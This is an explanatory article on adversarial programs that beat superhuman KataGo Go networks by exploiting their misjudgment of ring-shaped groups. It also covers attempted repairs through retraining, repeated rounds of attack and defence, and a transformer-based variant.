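| December 2023 | Continuous-adversary | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Continuous-adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Big-adversary | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
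| May 2024 | Big-adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The continuous-adversary and the big-adversary both capture rings of stones, while the gift-adversary uses a different strategy. The last column counts all the training behind each adversary, including that of the older adversary it started from. The big-adversary's further training alone took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of the compute used to train KataGo's May 2024 network.

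KataGo's developers blocked the first two of the new attacks. In February 2024 they added positions from the gift-adversary and the continuous-adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the continuous-adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift-adversary's had fallen from 91% at 512 visits to zero in 200 games. This repair worked faster than the first, which had needed several hundred million training steps to have a large effect. But the big-adversary, trained against the network that had learned from both attacks, won most of its games with a longer, larger ring.

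The big-adversary also did well against older networks. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games against the December 2023 network, more than the continuous-adversary, which had trained against that network for almost four times as long. The continuous-adversary builds nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's retraining left fewer kinds of ring that work, which pushed the adversary towards a narrow attack. They also guess that the adversary happened upon a version of the attack that was hard to improve.

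The retraining doesn't seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play much. Both later networks reach a superhuman level with 64 visits a move, whereas the 2022 network needed roughly 128. But the later networks also had a more efficient design and more training of every kind, and there was no otherwise identical network trained without the ring positions for comparison.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues trained the gift-adversary from an early checkpoint of the cyclic-adversary, from before it had learned to make rings. They hoped it would find a new strategy.

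The adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing. In the simplest form of this pattern, KataGo has a stone on the middle of three points in a row. It adds a stone at one end, leaving the two stones with a single liberty at the other end. The adversary plays there and captures both. KataGo now needs to recapture the stone that took them by playing on the middle point again, but this would restore the exact position from before it added the second stone. The rules forbid that to prevent endless repetition. Because KataGo can't recapture, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life.

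The gift would be pointless even if KataGo could recapture, since the board would return to its earlier state. KataGo had also trained under the rule that forbids this recapture, and its network has an input that marks forbidden moves.

The mistake that the gift-adversary exploits probably has a different cause from the error about rings. It involves no ring, and KataGo only needs to look a few moves ahead to see the danger, so more search soon corrects it. The gift-adversary's win rate drops sharply when KataGo searches with more than about 1,024 visits. Attacks on rings can get round extra search by setting deeper traps.

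In these respects the gift attack is more like the pass-adversary's trick, which also depended on the rules and failed against a modest search. The gift attack seems to need a particular version of the repetition rule. Some rules forbid repeating a position only if the same player is to move. Under those rules KataGo could recapture, because it was KataGo's turn before the gift and would be the adversary's turn after the recapture.

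Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudge the positions the gift-adversary creates, so the flaw was not a side effect of recent training. Yet the gift-adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even at only 4 visits a move. Two networks can evidently share a flaw even if only one of them plays the moves that lead to it. One possible explanation is that KataGo's training leaves many small, unrelated gaps, in which case the gift attack would support the shallow-flaw reading. KataGo's developers fixed this gap with added positions, but Tseng and colleagues don't report training a second adversary from the same early checkpoint against the May 2024 network, so a variation on the gift might still work.

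### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers keep the share of ring positions low because they want a strong player above all. Tseng and colleagues cared more about resistance to attack and were willing to lose some strength. They alternately trained the 2022 network, as the victim, and the original cyclic-adversary. In each of nine rounds, the victim played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once the victim's win rate stopped rising, the adversary trained against the new victim.

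They chose the 18% after trying different mixtures of data. With too many games against the adversary, the network often became much weaker at normal Go, and with too few it was slow to learn the defence.

Defence was fast and took far less compute than attack. Every victim learned to beat the previous round's adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and the victims kept beating earlier adversaries, probably because all the old games stayed in the training data. Most of the first round's improvement came in 14 GPU-days. All nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Even so, the victims rarely reached a 100% win rate against adversaries that play very badly, and they still lost a substantial share of games when they searched 16 visits or fewer.

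At 4,096 visits, the final victim was about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network and lost 66% of their games. Its estimated rating of 5,017 was still far above any human's. The games against adversaries may not account for all of the lost strength, since the researchers also simplified KataGo's self-play, for example by leaving out handicap games.

They then attacked the final victim in three ways. One adversary continued from the eighth round. The other two, the atari-adversary and the stall-adversary, had no access to any of the intermediate victims, and so they resemble an outsider who meets only the finished program. ("Atari" is the Go term for a group that has only one liberty left.)

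| Adversary | Starting point | Share of victim's compute | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth round | Eighth-round adversary | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Atari-adversary | Early checkpoint of the original | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Stall-adversary | Finished original adversary | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

The 26% covers the original adversary and all nine rounds of attack, and the victim's total includes the compute for the first eight rounds of attack as well as all of KataGo's ordinary training. The ninth round of attack alone took 1,005 GPU-days, which is under 4% of the victim's total but more than three times the compute used for all nine rounds of defence. The attack therefore looks small compared with the compute needed to build a superhuman Go program, but large compared with the compute needed to repair one.

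The atari-adversary and the stall-adversary searched slightly more than their victim when it used 512 visits, but the extra search doesn't explain their wins. With only 64 visits, they and the gift-adversary still won between 55% and 91% of games against their respective victims at 512 visits. With no search, the three won between 13% and 29%.

#### The same idea in different shapes

All nine adversaries won by capturing a ring, but they did so in different ways. The second-round adversary put a very large group inside the ring. In rounds four to six, the adversary claimed an area and let the victim invade it, so that the invading stones formed the ring. In rounds seven and eight, the group inside the ring contained kos. The ninth adversary also began with kos, then abandoned them for a small diamond of stones, which the victim surrounded with a square.

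Each repaired network learned to handle the rings it had encountered, then lost to the next variation. According to Tseng and colleagues, human players would hardly notice the differences between these variations, and anyone who can beat one can almost certainly beat the others. The player with the ring generally has to capture the group inside it in time, which is easy because that group has few liberties.

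The ninth adversary also won 66% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096, although it had not trained against that network. One victim had learned about rings from hand-made positions and the other by playing adversaries, but both were vulnerable to the same attack. This is strong evidence for the competence-gap reading, because a network that had learned a general rule from either kind of training should have handled a new shape.

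#### Rings built from bamboo joints

The atari-adversary produces the most unusual ring by getting its victim to build a large one that contains several bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two parallel pairs of stones separated by two adjacent empty points. If the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner plays on the other and keeps the pairs connected, so the shape is strong in normal play.

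The adversary leaves many of its own stones around the ring in atari, where the victim could capture them at any time. Once it has surrounded the ring, it threatens to split one of the joints. The victim makes the usual reply and connects, but this uses up one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on its next move. The victim should have captured one of the stones in atari instead.

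The atari-adversary started from an early checkpoint that won by surrounding one huge group with single stones, a method older than the attack on rings. It kept much of that method and made the huge group a ring. It may therefore exploit both the error about rings and KataGo's known difficulty with very large groups that are running out of liberties. Breaking the ring without changing the number of liberties would help separate the two weaknesses, but Tseng and colleagues don't report that test for these positions.

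The stall-adversary passes on its first few moves and then captures a ring. When it plays Black, this strategy works only because a KataGo setting stops the victim from passing in reply, which would end the game and give the victim the win on komi. The researchers expect that without this setting, the adversary would have found another way to attack rings.

#### When an attack fails

The ninth adversary won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits, so the low win rates of other adversaries at that setting don't show that the repaired victim is safe when it searches a lot. An attack's success depends heavily on where its training starts and on luck. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims, but the ninth adversary beat those victims too, so the earlier failures don't show that those victims were harder to beat.

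A failed attack is weak evidence that a program is safe. The original cyclic-adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked at high visits. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from a copy of the 2022 KataGo network, its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million training steps. Its superhuman skill at Go did not help it learn to exploit a superhuman opponent, at least for as long as they ran the training.

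### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to see whether convolution caused the error about rings. The new network had the same inputs and kinds of output as KataGo's and learned from scratch by self-play.

The finished network has 16 layers and took about 563 GPU-days to train, a small fraction of what KataGo had used. It is weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computation. At 32,768 visits a move its estimated rating was 3,863, just below the highest that any human had reached, and at 65,536 it was 3,974. The researchers ran it on KGS, where it rose to ninth place, and it won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed this opening, until its developers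 added positions to the training. The transformer was trained without those positions and had the same weakness.

The weakness with rings also persisted in the transformer. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After more training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. That training took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer, and the adversary's total training compute was 467% of the transformer's.

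One objection to ruling out convolution as the cause is that a 16-layer transformer may be too shallow to judge a shape that stretches across the board. To address this, the researchers built a position with a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where distances are shorter. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%. At 2,048 visits it judged the original position correctly too. The researchers don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

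They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way for comparison. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional network, so that attack doesn't depend on the type of network. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and the original adversary did better against them as they got stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower level of strength, which suggests that transformers may resist the attack slightly better. That fits the smaller errors that Ju and colleagues found in a network with some transformer layers, although they didn't train a new adversary against it.

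### Games against people and other programs

Tseng and colleagues report no games between the new adversaries and either human players or other teams' programs, such as Leela Zero. They argue that amateurs could defend against every one of these attacks. That seems very likely, but it is a judgement, whereas the original adversary's rank of 17 kyu was measured.

Games on small boards give a little evidence that the adversaries learned some ordinary Go. On 7-by-7 and 8-by-8 boards, they won some games as Black without any trick. The researchers think komi favoured Black on these boards, and that the games were short enough for a small network to learn its victim's usual moves. The tricks appeared only on boards of at least 11 by 11.

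Kellin Pelrine again studied the games and tried to copy the attacks without a computer's help:

- **Transformer:** this was the easiest to beat, and Pelrine captured a ring while it searched 65,536 visits a move.
- **Big ring:** he beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.
- **Continuous-adversary's ring:** he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the same network at 512 visits. In the winning game, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have kept KataGo from looking further.
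- **Gift:** it worked when KataGo searched only one visit a move, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed.

The gift is hard to copy because KataGo offers it only when there are no valuable moves elsewhere, but KataGo is then also more likely to examine the area and find the adversary's next move. A program with access to KataGo's network can balance these conditions more precisely than a person can.

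### How much harder the attacks became

The repairs made KataGo harder to attack. The original adversary won 72% of its games even at 10 million visits, while none of the new attacks on the retrained convolutional networks won that often at just 65,536 visits. An outsider's attack on the network from the nine rounds stalled at high visits, and an expert who knew the idea sometimes needed many attempts. These gains support the shallow-flaw reading because they came from a little extra training, with no change to the program's design.

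None of the repaired programs withstood attack, however. Tseng and colleagues also compared the adversaries with an ordinary opponent by having each victim play a copy of itself whose amount of search was fixed. A victim beats its copy more often as its own search increases, and if a repair worked, extra search should help at least as much against an adversary. It did against the gift-adversary and the atari-adversary, but the victims needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries, all of which attack rings, than to beat their copies.

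The competence-gap reading explains this difference better. The mistakes that more search easily corrects look like ordinary local errors, and within months training removed the ones that the gift-adversary exploited. The error about rings survived every repair, including those aimed at it. A defender of the shallow-flaw reading could still reply that the repairs were small. Rings appeared in well under 1% of KataGo's games, and the nine rounds covered only a few variations because the researchers ran out of computing budget.

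Training on a large enough collection of attacks might repair the weakness, but finding attacks seems to be the bottleneck. Researchers could look for more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, or train the program against a population of opponents so that self-play discovers them. They could also let the victim keep learning while the adversary trains, so that the adversary would no longer have the advantage of a fixed target.

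### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

When Tseng and colleagues attacked the May 2024 network, KataGo had just begun releasing newer, larger networks with 28 blocks. The researchers left these out because running them would have taken extra engineering work. According to KataGo's news page, a contributor known as hzy and the company ZhiziGo supplied a still larger 40-block network in April 2026, and it was the strongest network with a reliable rating as of July.

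KataGo's network names include how much data each network has trained on. The latest network in the main series in July 2026 had trained on 5.9 billion positions, compared with 4.3 billion for the May 2024 network. If ring positions have kept the same share of the games, the latest network has had more than twice as much training on them. But the ratings can't show whether this has helped, because they come only from games between KataGo networks, which seldom attack each other's rings.

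KataGo has also moved to transformers. The release notes for KataGo 1.16.5, from May 2026, describe experimental support for training them, although the program that plays the games couldn't yet run them. KataGo released a transformer network around the end of July, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. AI Sensei says the new network misreads fewer complicated fights. By late August, KaTrain, a program for playing against KataGo, came with KataGo 1.18.1.

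Neither KataGo's news page nor AI Sensei's notice mentions the problem with rings. The earlier transformer result gives no reason to expect the change of design alone to fix it, but that transformer was small and had no ring positions in its training. If KataGo's new transformer trained on the project's usual games, it combines two repairs, the new design and training on ring positions, that Tseng and colleagues tested only separately. Fewer misreadings in fights would make the network stronger in ordinary play, but the earlier networks also grew stronger while remaining open to attack. Testing whether the weakness remains would require training a new adversary against the 2026 networks. Continuing from an existing adversary took only 293 GPU-days in 2024, though games against larger networks would take more computation.
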